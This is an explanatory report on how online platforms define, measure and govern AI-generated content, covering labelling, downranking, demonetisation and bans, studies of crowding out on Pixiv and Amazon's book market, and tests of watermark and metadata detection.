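# Governing AI-generated content on platforms through labels, ranking, payment and bans

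## AI-generated content on platforms and the tools used to govern it

Social networks, video sites, music services, art galleries and question-and-answer sites depend on material that their users upload. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a growing share of that material has come from generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video from a short written instruction (a prompt). Platforms now try to identify AI-generated posts. Depending on the site, they label these posts, show them to fewer people, refuse to pay for them or take them down, and a few sites ban them altogether. Researchers call this platform governance, meaning the rules a platform sets for what people post and the ways it enforces them. It is not yet known whether any of these measures keep the content good and the human contributors active for years rather than weeks.

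### Generated or assisted?

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video produced wholly or mostly by a generative model. AI-assisted content is a person's own work in which AI did part of the job, such as editing, writing a first draft or adding a visual effect. There is no clear line between the two, because word processors and video editors now include generative features, so a rule that treats them differently has to set a cut-off.

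Platforms define AI-generated content very differently. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, examined the public rules of 40 popular platforms and found only nine that defined AI-generated content or a related term. TikTok's definition covered any image, video or audio that machine learning had generated or modified. Pixiv, a Japanese site for illustrators, counted only works made entirely or mostly by AI. A drawing with a hand-drawn figure and an AI-generated background would therefore count as AI-generated content on TikTok but not on Pixiv.

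Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026, an edit counts as manipulation if it changes the meaning, whereas Pixiv goes by who did most of the work. Cropping, colour correction and rescaling don't count under the guidelines, but inserting an object or altering a face does, even if a person made the rest. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) uses these guidelines as the standard for an audit of four platforms. A press photograph with one AI-made missile added would count as human work on Pixiv and as manipulated media under the guidelines. The difference matters legally because EU law now imposes disclosure duties for deepfakes, which it defines as generated or manipulated media that resembles real people, things or events and falsely appears authentic.

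Some services no longer use a single yes-or-no disclosure of AI use. Spotify's disclosure scheme, as Gao and colleagues describe it, covers vocals, instrumentals and post-production separately.

### AI slop and why it pays

AI slop is a pejorative term for AI-generated content that people see as low in effort or quality, usually produced in bulk. Kommers et al. (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that anyone will find a formal boundary around it and describe its typical features instead. Slop is typically superficially competent, with correct grammar or photorealistic images but little craft or intent. A quick prompt replaces work that would otherwise take skill, and its makers can produce it in quantity for a mass audience.

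Calling content "slop" is a judgement of its quality, not its origin. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) found that readers sometimes see slop in text that people wrote, and that plenty of AI text does not read as slop. A platform that acts against everything AI-generated will therefore penalize some good work and miss bad work made by people. When LinkedIn added a button for reporting slop in July 2026, its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, wrote that "slop is hard to define and the definition changes" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*). Scholars also disagree about whether slop is bad. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) describes a dispute between those who think it meets a demand for very specific content that human creators cannot serve at scale, and critics who point to hidden social costs and the erosion of creative communities.

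A video that costs *c* to make and has a probability *p* of taking off and earning *v* is profitable on average when *p* × *v* is greater than *c*. In a hypothetical example where one video in a thousand takes off and earns $500, the average video earns 50 cents. That is too little to justify an afternoon of filming, but a generated clip that costs five cents makes an average profit of 45 cents, so it makes sense to post as many as the platform will accept.

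The technology outlet 404 Media called this a brute-force attack on the algorithms. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group AI Forensics, compares it to trying every combination on a lock. Software agents can now research trends, generate the clips and schedule the posts from a single prompt. Costs are similarly low on the open web, where the trade publication PPC Land describes a network of more than 200 sites that produced clickbait articles for as little as $2.25 each. The returns come mostly from advertising. Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* (2025) cites the example of a YouTube channel of generated videos about an adventurous kitten.

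### How a post finds its audience

On a large platform, software called a recommender system picks most of what people see. It typically first gathers a pool of candidate posts from the millions available, then scores each one by how likely the user is to watch, like, comment on or share it, and puts the highest scores at the top. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* lists follows, likes, category preferences and earlier scrolling among the signals TikTok uses. A new account has no history, so TikTok starts it with popular videos that suit a broad audience and the user's location and language.

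A post's reach is the number of people it is shown to. When a feed holds only posts from accounts that the user follows, an account's follower count roughly caps its reach. A recommender system removes that cap, so an unknown account can get a million views from one clip, and posting many clips in the hope that one spreads can work. The system scores each clip by the attention it predicts the clip will get. Whether a person or a model made the clip doesn't directly affect the score unless the company builds that in. Stanusch and colleagues note that someone who engages with synthetic videos will get more of them.

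### From upload to removal

Self-disclosure is a creator's declaration, at upload, that AI made the content. Under the rules that Gao and colleagues collected in 2025, YouTube, TikTok and Meta's apps generally required it for realistic video, such as an AI-generated clip of a flood in a real city, but not for minor edits or cartoons, such as an animated dragon.

Creators may not disclose their use of AI, so platforms also check for it themselves. A platform can look for a provenance signal, which is machine-readable evidence of origin in the file. The signal may be an invisible watermark or metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. If the platform finds no signal, it can run a detector, software that estimates from the pixels, sound or words whether AI made the content. Detectors can miss AI-generated content, and they can also wrongly flag human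 work. Honest creators have most reason to fear the second error, called a false positive.

If the platform concludes that the clip is AI-generated, it can add a label, which tells the audience that a post or account uses such material. TikTok creators cannot remove a label that the company has applied. Thirteen of the 40 platforms described automatic labelling in 2025, but Gao and colleagues found only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal labels applied to their own work by mistake.

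Downranking makes the recommender system show a post less often. A stricter rule removes the post's recommendation eligibility, so the system no longer shows it to people who do not follow the account. Medium, a site for essays, did this to fully AI-generated articles, and in July 2026 Snapchat did it to fully AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed. Pixiv instead lets viewers filter AI work out of their search results.

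Platforms can also demonetise a post, track or account by withholding its advertising revenue or royalties, even if they leave it up. Medium, Pixiv and Reddit barred people from earning money on AI-generated content, and writers whom Medium expelled from its payment programme on those grounds could not appeal.

The harshest tools are removing posts and closing accounts. Most platforms used these on AI-generated content only when it broke rules that apply equally to human work, such as those against scams, impersonation or hate speech. Yelp and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, also removed posts simply because AI had written them. In January 2026 YouTube terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers under its policy on inauthentic content. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* notes criticism that the terminations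 also affected legitimate creators who never show their faces.

If creators don't declare whether they used AI, platforms must rely on detection for every decision after upload. A single false positive can then cause a human creator's work to be labeled as AI-generated, lose reach and earn less. Gao and colleagues observed that Medium and Yelp relied more on downranking than on comprehensive detection and removal, and interpreted this as a practical response to unreliable detection, especially for text.

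### What forty platforms had written down

The same study is the best baseline for what platforms had in place by mid-2025. Researchers at the University of Chicago, with one co-author from Google, selected 20 platforms from an earlier study of content moderation and 20 more from a ranking of the most visited websites. Between April and June 2025 they scraped 2,518 pages of terms, help articles and company announcements, and two of them coded the 431 passages that dealt with AI-generated content. Of the 40 platforms, 27 had explicit rules for such content and 13 relied on their general policies. The explicit rules fell into six kinds.

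| Kind of rule | Platforms (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Existing content rules also cover AI-generated content | 25 |
| Disclosure by creators, or labels | 18 |
| Education and feed controls for users | 17 |
| Safeguards on the platform's own AI tools | 14 |
| Limits on earning money from AI-generated content | 6 |
| Extra limits on posting or distributing it | 5 |

The most common rule adds little, since it only confirms that fraud made with AI is still fraud. Rules on quality and payment are the rarest, even though the economics of slop suggest looking there first, and they came mainly from sites for art, writing, music and expertise. YouTube, TikTok and Facebook were not among the six platforms with AI-specific limits on earnings. Seventeen of the 40 platforms offered their own generative tools, so many of the companies writing rules for AI content were also helping users make it. These findings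 call for some caution because the study records written rules, which may differ from enforcement, and because Google, which owns YouTube, paid for it.

Platforms have tightened their rules considerably since the survey. Within weeks of it, in July 2025, YouTube revised its guidelines on mass-produced and repetitious videos. By August 2026, *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) listed newer measures at eight platforms. Pinterest, for example, lets users limit AI content in their feeds, and X has restricted earnings from AI-generated deepfakes. LinkedIn withdrew its "enhance your post" writing tool in the same week that it introduced the slop button. Meta, by contrast, launched an image generator in July 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg told investors that it and a companion video model would "dramatically expand the universe of content" on its services.

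### How much of it there is

The percentage of content that is AI-generated is hard to interpret without knowing which content was counted. The AI-generated share of new uploads, which the music service Deezer publishes for its own catalogue, can differ greatly from the AI-generated share of what people see.

In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues set up new accounts that appeared to be in Spain, Germany and Poland and searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags such as #health, #history and #trump. Two people independently judged whether the top 30 results for each hashtag contained AI imagery, without seeing captions or labels. About a quarter of the TikTok results did. The share on Instagram was about 5% according to the report's text, though its country-by-country figures come to between 2% and 3%. Accounts that specialise in automated AI posting supplied over 80% of the AI content in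 the TikTok results. The researchers chose some topics because AI images about them had already gone viral, which probably raised the numbers.

Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing tools, opened a new TikTok account and classified the first 500 videos by hand. In data from May 2026, it counted 294 of them, or 59%, as slop. The same exercise on YouTube Shorts had earlier found 104 out of 500. Each result comes from a single account. Kapwing also counted any video with obviously AI-generated visuals as slop, regardless of quality, so the results are better read as a measure of visible AI. In Kapwing's larger sample of 10,742 videos from popular tags, the rate was 57.4% in the children's category and 35% in science and education, but under 2% in fitness, music and fashion.

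For text, the figures that circulate most come from Pangram, which sells AI detection. Its browser extension scans posts as people scroll, and users who opted in supplied 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words between April and June 2026. The Decoder gives the share that Pangram's detector classed as fully AI-generated:

| Platform | 50–250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
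| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

This method has the advantage of capturing posts that people actually came across. But people who install an AI detector are not a random sample of LinkedIn's users, and the claimed false positive rate of one in 10,000 is Pangram's own figure. Averages also hide differences between posts and replies. According to PPC Land's account of the data, 98.1% of Reddit replies were human, while 11.6% of top-level posts, the ones most readers see, were AI-written.

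Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* provides a measure from outside the industry for the web as a whole, using 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the public web. Fortune (2026) reports that 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship by July 2026, up from about 2% five years earlier. The share was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. Pew used an open detector that Pangram built, so the two sets of figures share any blind spots Pangram has. The detector also flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably written by humans, but that error rate is far too small to explain the rise.

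### Ecosystem health

These percentages don't show how well a platform is doing, because a site could benefit from being half AI-generated or be losing its best writers when only 5% of its content is. Ecosystem health, meaning how well a platform sustains itself over time, has four parts that researchers can measure.

One outcome is the quality of what people see, as judged by raters or accuracy checks, with widely viewed posts counting for more than posts nobody opens. Another is how many humans post, how often, and whether newcomers stay. The worry is crowding out, in which human creators post less or leave because AI-generated work takes their audience or income. A third is the variety of subjects, styles and sources, which can shrink even while each post improves. A fourth is audience trust, meaning whether people believe what they see, including genuine posts.

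Participation and quality can move in opposite directions. In an experiment by Moller and colleagues, summarised by Gao and colleagues, generative AI tools raised participation but lowered perceived authenticity and the quality of conversation. A platform that tracked only the number of posts would have recorded a success. When Stack Overflow tested a banner reminding users of its ban on AI-generated answers, it reported fewer posts flagged as AI and no significant change in answer rates. That is encouraging for contributor activity, at least during the test, but neither number measures whether the answers improved or programmers trusted them more.

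## What AI-generated content does to human creators and to overall quality

The main argument for restricting AI-generated content is that it will crowd out human creators and eventually leave a site with fewer good works than it would otherwise have had. Evidence from Pixiv shows that human creators can lose attention and post less. It is much harder to show that content gets worse as a result, and research on Amazon's book market partly suggests the opposite.

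### Pixiv after NovelAI

Pixiv hosts anime- and manga-style art and had more than 100 million registered users by 2024. On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan added an image generator to its NovelAI service that was unusually good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. That November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of new comics. NovelAI could produce a convincing single picture, but details such as shirt buttons and guitar straps changed from one picture to the next, which is a serious problem in a comic.

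Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, treated this difference as a natural experiment, a comparison of groups that an event affected differently. They used about 10.5 million posts from April 2021 to March 2023 to compare 674,668 illustrators with 59,887 comic artists, all of whom had posted before the launch. Suppose illustrators' monthly uploads had fallen to 80% of their earlier level and comic artists' uploads to 89%. Dividing 0.80 by 0.89 would remove changes that affected both groups, such as those from a holiday or a site outage, and leave a fall of about 10% as the effect of AI. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups' uploads would otherwise have moved together, as they did in the eight months before the launch.

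Illustrators' uploads fell by an estimated 10.1% relative to comic artists' uploads. Pixiv users bookmark pictures they like, and the number of new bookmarks per illustration fell even more, by 28.5% to 32.4%, depending on the statistical controls. Bookmarks matter to illustrators because many of them hope to turn viewers into paying subscribers.

Very few existing artists had switched to AI (about 0.5% of illustrators). Newcomers made most of the generated images. Newcomers who used AI for illustration uploaded about 15 works a month, while established illustrators averaged 1.6. Among illustrations no more than three months old, AI-generated ones received an average of 63 bookmarks a month and the rest received 75.

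The effect varied a great deal among illustrators:

| Illustrators | Change in uploads, relative to comic artists |
|---|---|
| All | −10.1% |
| Commercial (at least half of posts link to a shop or subscription page) | −14.3% |
| Non-commercial | −9.4% |
| Most active 1% | about −15% |
| Rest of the more active half | −7% to −10% |
| Least active half | about +7% |

Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches and details, though they had no data on such uses. The pattern also helps explain why earlier studies, which looked at prominent or highly productive creators, found larger declines of 21% to 38%.

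If competition caused the fall, it should be worse where AI competed most directly. Most work on Pixiv is fan art, so Kim and colleagues grouped posts by franchise, such as Pokémon or Genshin Impact. For each franchise, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. They estimate that a franchise with a ratio of 0.5 lost about 45% more of its bookmarks per post than one with no AI images, and about 7% more of its uploads. The bookmark result is statistically strong, but the upload result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold (*p* = 0.075). The comparison between franchises therefore gives stronger evidence that AI images took viewers than that they discouraged artists.

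Illustrators also adapted. The 15% whose usual tags (descriptions such as "black hair") were most popular with AI users cut their use of heavily affected tags by around two percentage points, from about a fifth of cases. The 15% whose franchises were most exposed spread their work across more franchises, for example by adding Naruto pictures to a portfolio of Pokémon, but the increase was only 0.06 franchises a month on a base of a little over one. Kim and colleagues interpret this spreading as hedging, since AI images are less likely to flood several franchises at once.

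The 10.1% estimate may understate the loss of contributors, which matters for ecosystem health, because Kim and colleagues kept each creator in the data only from that person's first post to their last. An illustrator who quit for good in November 2022 therefore drops out of the sample instead of counting as zero from December onwards, and the figure mostly describes people who posted less often. The estimate could also be too high, because some viewers may have moved from illustrations to comics, which would widen the gap between the groups, and some artists may have moved their posts to other sites. The researchers couldn't collect the images, so they did not measure whether the art got better or worse.

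Artists may also withdraw because they resent the use of their work. Peukert and colleagues (2024) found that photographers on the image site Unsplash uploaded less when AI developers used their pictures for training. Resentment could explain some of the fall on Pixiv, but it does not easily explain why bookmarks, which come from viewers, fell most in the franchises with the most AI images.

### Pixiv already had labels and a filter

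Pixiv responded within weeks of NovelAI's launch. According to pixiv's *We have released new features addressing AI-generated work* (2022), the site introduced a declaration for AI-generated work, a visible label and a filter on 31 October. It added separate rankings for AI work on desktop and mobile on 1 November, and in the app from 7 November. Crowding out still occurred during the six months after the launch that Kim and colleagues studied, although these tools were in place for about five of them.

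The study can't show how much the labels and filters helped, because illustrators and comic artists got them at the same time, which left no group without them. The fall might have been larger if Pixiv had done nothing, but this version of the tools was not enough to prevent it. The filter was off unless a user found it in the settings, and even then the option was called "Display fewer". Automaton's *pixiv to tackle the issue of AI art misuse, imitation, data collection* (2023) reports that in May 2023 Pixiv acknowledged that many users did not know about the filter and promised to make it easier to find. Pixiv also announced measures against users who submit large numbers of works in a short time.

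Kim and colleagues recommend dedicated pages for human art and limits on mass uploading. Separate rankings are similar to the first idea, but they affect only people who browse rankings, and a search page could still mix human and AI work. Upload limits came after the period the study covers. The researchers ended their data in March 2023 because Pixiv changed its rules that May, so the study doesn't show whether the tighter rules worked.

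### From cheap supply to lower returns

Six months is too short to show whether a fall in posting will continue or level off. Economists use models to predict this, but the predictions depend heavily on assumptions about audiences and creators.

*The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms* (Zhang, 2024) models a market where people and AI both supply content. Human supply is α + β*p*, where *p* is the price, α is the amount people would make without payment and β is how strongly they respond to payment. AI supply is zero when the price is below AI's tiny production cost and unlimited when the price is above it. Demand falls as the price rises. On a free social network, *p* can stand for whatever a post earns its creator.

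In a simple example, people supply 20 + 2*p* works at price *p*, and audiences demand 90 − 5*p*. Without AI, supply equals demand at a price of 10, and people make 40 works. If AI can supply any number of works at a cost close to zero, the price falls to about zero. Audiences then want 90 works, of which people make 20 and AI makes 70. Human output halves, while total consumption more than doubles.

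Zhang concludes that unlimited supply can leave the market with no equilibrium, and that platforms must step in. This goes too far, since the market in the example settles at a lower price. The example depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that audiences treat human and generated works as interchangeable, since Zhang adds the two supplies together and sells them at one price. If people preferred human work and could recognise it, its price would not have to fall to the cost of generating a clip. The second is that people make 20 works (α) without any reward, so human output never falls below that level. A site full of hobbyists should therefore lose less human work than a site full of professionals, which is consistent with the larger fall among Pixiv's commercial illustrators.

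Zhang also includes information overload, but models it oddly, with the benefit to users rising with the quality of content up to a point and then falling. Overload presumably comes from the quantity of content, which the formula does not capture. The model also predicts both more traffic for the biggest creators and more room for niche ones, but does not show which effect is larger.

*Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a platform that trains its own generator on creators' work. Each creator's share of attention is the quality of their work divided by the total quality of all work on the site, including the AI's. Suppose ten creators each make work of quality 10, and the site's traffic is worth $1,200. Without the generator, each creator earns $120. If they all let the platform train on their work and the generator reaches a quality of 50, each creator's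 share falls from 10/100 to 10/150, and their direct income falls to $80. The remaining $400 goes to the generator.

The platform can return some of that $400 to the creators who share their work. Returning all of it would bring them back to $120 each, while returning 12% would leave each with $84.80. Creators might still agree to share at 12%. If nobody else shares, a creator who joins earns about $121 instead of $120, because they alone collect the payment. If everybody shares, a creator who pulls out drops from $84.80 to about $83. Each creator therefore earns more by sharing whatever the others do, but all ten end up far worse off than if they had all refused, which Keinan and Ben-Porat compare to the prisoner's dilemma. This arithmetic holds the quality of everyone's work fixed, whereas in the full model creators also choose how much effort to put in.

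This model assumes that traffic depends only on the quality of human work, so the platform loses visitors if creators cut back, which gives it a reason to keep those creators. The model leaves out any traffic that generated content might attract. If that content raised traffic by 50%, each creator in the example would again earn $120, from a smaller share of a larger total. Pixiv's interests could differ from its artists' because, as Kim and colleagues point out, AI users may raise the site's revenue by bringing in new viewers, even while they take attention from human artists.

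### When falling returns lower quality

Lower returns reduce quality only if the people who leave would have made better work than those who stay or replace them. Cao (2026) argues in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* that they would, because buyers can no longer tell skilled work from cheap imitations.

Cao reasons that an evaluator, such as a journal or a platform, will inspect work only when *g* × Δ*q* is at least as large as the cost of inspection. *g* is how reliably an inspection separates skilled from unskilled work, from 0 to 1, and Δ*q* is how much more the skilled work is worth. If a skilled post is worth 8 cents more and *g* is 0.5, inspection is worth up to 4 cents a post. Better generators lower *g* because their output looks more like skilled work. Once inspection costs more than it is worth, everyone receives a reward based on the average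 value of all the work.

Imagine 100 human works worth 10 each and 50 generated works worth 2 each. The average is (1,000 + 100) ÷ 150, or about 7.3. Human creators whose costs are higher than that stop, which lowers the average, so more of them stop. What happens next depends on how much it costs people to make things:

| | Human works, if costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 | Human works, if costs are spread evenly from 5 to 10 |
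|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 |
| After one round | 73 | 47 |
| After two rounds | 68 | 17 |
| After three rounds | 66 | 0 |
| In the end | 65 | 0 |

If some human creators can work at very low cost, the market loses about a third of its human work and then stabilises. If every creator needs at least 5 to cover their costs, they all eventually leave. Good work that takes years of practice is probably closer to the second case, so a platform might keep most of its human contributors and still lose its best ones.

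Cao treats content platforms as the most advanced case of this erosion, since they reward watch time and clicks regardless of how a post was made. But these rewards can still favor quality. If viewers watch a skilled video to the end and skip a generated one, the skilled video gets more reach and more money, and rewards don't collapse to an average. The spiral happens only if engagement is a poor guide to quality, which is plausible for a medical video that sounds convincing but is wrong, and less so for a comedy sketch.

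If viewers enjoy generated work as much as human work, it is less clear that anything has gone wrong. Cao accepts that replacing expensive human work may be efficient for goods that people only consume, provided the quality is equal. The worry is greater for knowledge, because today's research and writing train the next generation of experts and models. Cheap machine-made cloth never made looms harder to design, but a shortage of people with deep experience could leave nobody able to judge generated work.

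Quality can also fall even if no creators leave. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with professional illustrators and found that AI sped up the early part of a job but made further effort less worthwhile. A significant number of the illustrators accepted a worse final picture to save time.

### The case for more content

Keinan and Ben-Porat hold the number of creators fixed, and Cao focuses on those who leave, but generative AI also lets people publish who could not have written a novel or drawn a character before. Nobody can reliably predict which books or songs will succeed, so more attempts should produce more successes. Suppose one book in 1,000 is excellent and authors release 100,000 a month, so 100 excellent books come out each month. If AI adds 200,000 books a month, each half as likely to be excellent, readers get another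 100 excellent ones. The weak books do little harm so long as rankings and reviews keep them out of the way.

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied an image marketplace and found that AI images crowded out the production of other images. But so many sellers entered with AI that both the images on offer and the images customers bought became better and more varied. AI can therefore crowd out other work while improving overall quality, at least in a market where buyers want a suitable picture and may not care who made it.

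In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that monthly releases of English-language ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram's AI detector. The share with detected AI text was close to zero through 2022 and passed 60% during 2025. That share includes books that were only partly AI-written, but these made up about 5% of the sample.

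Readers used the AI books much less. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books received 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month, after adjusting for how long each had been on sale. Their average star rating was 4.22, against 4.46 for the other books. Much of the gap in ratings arose because less experienced and less popular authors were more likely to use AI. When the researchers compared AI and non-AI books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

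The extra books still had some value, because they added to the number of moderately popular titles. Among each month's new releases in a category, the 500th most popular book had more readers than the 500th had before the surge, even though the average book had fewer. The top 200 were not detectably more popular than before, so the benefit was weaker than the optimistic argument predicts. Popularity is an imperfect measure of merit, and a poor one for a specialist book with few potential readers.

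Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that the gain to readers rose from under 1% of consumer surplus, the value people get from books beyond what they pay for them, in 2023 to about 7% in 2025. The size of the gain is sensitive to the method. In the January 2026 version of their paper, they projected a long-run gain of a quarter to a half. In the newest version, with "Quality" in the title changed to "Usage", they describe the gain only as modest.

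They found no displacement of established authors either. Authors who had published before ChatGPT released more books after 2023, and their output of books without AI text stayed stable. One likely reason for the difference from Pixiv is that many writers took up AI themselves. In an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, 45% said they used it in their work. On Pixiv almost none of the existing artists switched to AI, so they faced the competition without speeding up their own production.

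### More books, less money for each

Human creators can lose income even when their output holds steady. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracks the sales of 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. It counts a book as substantially AI-written if Pangram's detector, run on the full text, flagged more than 25% of its passages. These books made up 20% of the sample but brought in 11.3% of the revenue. Their share of sales rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. A few did very well, and the most successful earned $643,000 from 80,431 copies.

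The main result is that the catalogue grew 38-fold while quarterly revenue grew ninefold. Both figures exaggerate the change because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. The catalogue therefore starts almost empty, and it would have grown 13-fold by early 2026 even at a constant rate of release. The later quarters also include older titles that sell only occasionally, which lowers revenue per book whether or not AI is involved.

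A fairer comparison uses the same sales period for every book: any advance orders plus the first 90 days. On that measure, revenue per book rose in 2024 but was lower for books released in 2025 than for those released in 2023 in six of eight genres. For books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of eight. Poorly selling AI books could lower the overall average just by being counted in it, but that cannot explain the fall among human-written books. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI arrived latest and revenue per human-written book rose by 35%. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as evidence against a general slump.

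That is suggestive, but one genre could have boomed for other reasons, and the researchers describe their comparisons as associations. The mix of human authors may also have changed. If more beginners published without AI in 2025, or if successful authors left the no-AI group because they started using it lightly, that group's average revenue would have fallen even if no individual writer earned less. Following the same authors over time would help settle this.

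The two book studies are compatible, because readers can gain from a wider choice while each author earns less per title, and authors can respond by publishing more. In the theoretical models, this happens before creators leave. Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign that established authors had left by the end of 2025, but writers often have books in progress and other sources of income, so lower earnings might take years to affect what they publish.

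Chakrabarty and colleagues assessed variety by measuring how much of each book consisted of rare phrases of at least five words that already appeared in a handful of other books but nowhere in a large snapshot of the internet. The figure was 45.0% for the 50 top-earning books that were substantially AI-written, 37.7% for the 50 top-earning books with no AI text, and 19.1% for 200 books that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. Overlap of this kind does not prove copying. The prize books also belong mostly to different genres, and the gap between them and the human-written bestsellers shows that self-published genre fiction was already fairly formulaic without AI.

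## How platforms find out that a post was made with AI

Platforms that want to label, downrank or demonetise AI-generated content can ask uploaders to declare it, as Pixiv did for its labels and filter, or use detection software, which the studies of Amazon's books relied on. They can also read provenance signals in the uploaded file, or ask users and staff to judge the post. All four methods miss some AI-generated content.

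### Asking the creator

Asking creators whether they used AI costs a platform almost nothing, and they usually know the answer. YouTube asks about "AI use" in its upload form. Its *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to answer yes for realistic AI video and for AI-generated music that is the main focus of a video. They can answer no if AI helped with the script, blurred the background or cloned their own voice for the narration. Similar uses can fall under different rules, so an AI backdrop that makes a car seem to move needs no disclosure, but AI-generated extra footage of a real place does.

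Creators may forget to disclose AI use, misunderstand the rule or keep quiet to protect their view counts, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*. YouTube can remove videos or suspend creators from its payment programme if they repeatedly fail to disclose, but it needs other evidence that they used AI. X lets users label their own posts but doesn't require it. In the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected in August 2026, creators had added about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok, and the platforms had added the rest.

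### Reading signals in the file

A company that makes an AI generator can mark its output, so that a platform only has to read the mark. One kind of mark is C2PA metadata, which can also record later edits. It is stored separately from the image's pixels, so a screenshot doesn't preserve it. An invisible watermark changes the pixels themselves, so it can survive copying. According to The Next Web, Google has put its SynthID watermark on more than 100 billion images and videos, and OpenAI agreed in May 2026 to add it to its own images.

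These marks are good evidence that someone used AI, but their absence proves little. A file without one could have come from a camera or from a generator that adds no mark, or someone could have removed the mark.

On 21 September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues tested whether platforms detect the marks that AI tools put in their output. They asked ten popular tools for a hyperrealistic image and a hyperrealistic video of a person walking down a street. Three tools could supply only one or the other, which left 17 files. Fifteen contained a machine-readable signal, and the two from Luma had only a visible watermark. The researchers posted all 17 on Instagram, TikTok and X from empty accounts, and the eight videos on YouTube Shorts, which does not take images. After 24 hours the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

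Whether a file got a label depended on both the tool and the platform. Platforms labelled all seven uploads from Google's Gemini but only one of seven from the video generator Kling AI, although Kling's files contained metadata. TikTok lists C2PA metadata among the signals it uses, but it missed both of OpenAI's files, which contained it. YouTube also lists C2PA metadata, but it missed the videos from OpenAI and from Grok, the model built into X. X labelled everything from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway and nothing from the other six tools. Instagram and YouTube each labelled a Luma file that had no machine-readable signal, so they probably analyse the picture as well.

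An earlier test produced lower figures. In March 2026 Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on five platforms.

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test, March 2026 | Labelled by platform in the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
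| YouTube | about 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the September test covered more tools. If we count only its files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, Instagram labelled all five, TikTok three of five and YouTube one of two. Instagram has almost certainly improved, since it labelled only 15 of 105 images in March. The samples for TikTok and YouTube are too small to show whether they improved. Some of the improvement may be due to AI companies, because EU rules that began to apply on 2 August 2026 require them to mark their output. The longer trend is also upward, since the five platforms labelled only 169 of 516 posts in Indicator's first audit in 2025.

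Platforms also remove the marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts where they could and found that most of the original signals were gone. The only ones left were those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could read, which suggests that watermarks survived and metadata did not. TikTok consistently added a new C2PA record to the files it had labelled, YouTube added one to some of its labelled files, and Instagram and X mostly did not. If someone downloads a labelled video from Instagram and posts it on TikTok, TikTok may therefore have less evidence than Instagram had.

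A watermark helps only if the platform has software that can read it. In August 2026 Indicator looked for the public detection tools that the law now requires AI providers to offer. Seven of the providers it checked appeared to have none. Only one of the other providers had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator.

### Inferring it from the content

YouTube introduced automatic detection in May 2026. If a creator does not say whether they used AI and YouTube's systems detect significant photorealistic use, the company adds a label and notifies the creator. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* does not explain how the "internal signals" work or how often they are wrong. Rijsbosch and colleagues found a sharp rise in the labelled share of YouTube videos uploaded between July and September 2026. The new system may have caused the rise, but creators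 may also have uploaded more AI videos or disclosed more of them.

Detection is easier to study in music because researchers at Deezer have published their methods. A typical generator produces a compressed code, which a component called a decoder turns into sound. The decoder leaves faint, regular patterns that listeners rarely notice. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) passed 25,000 real tracks through nine decoder settings. The copies had the same tunes, singers and genres as the originals, so a classifier could learn to tell them apart only by the decoders' traces. The classifier was right 99.8% of the time.

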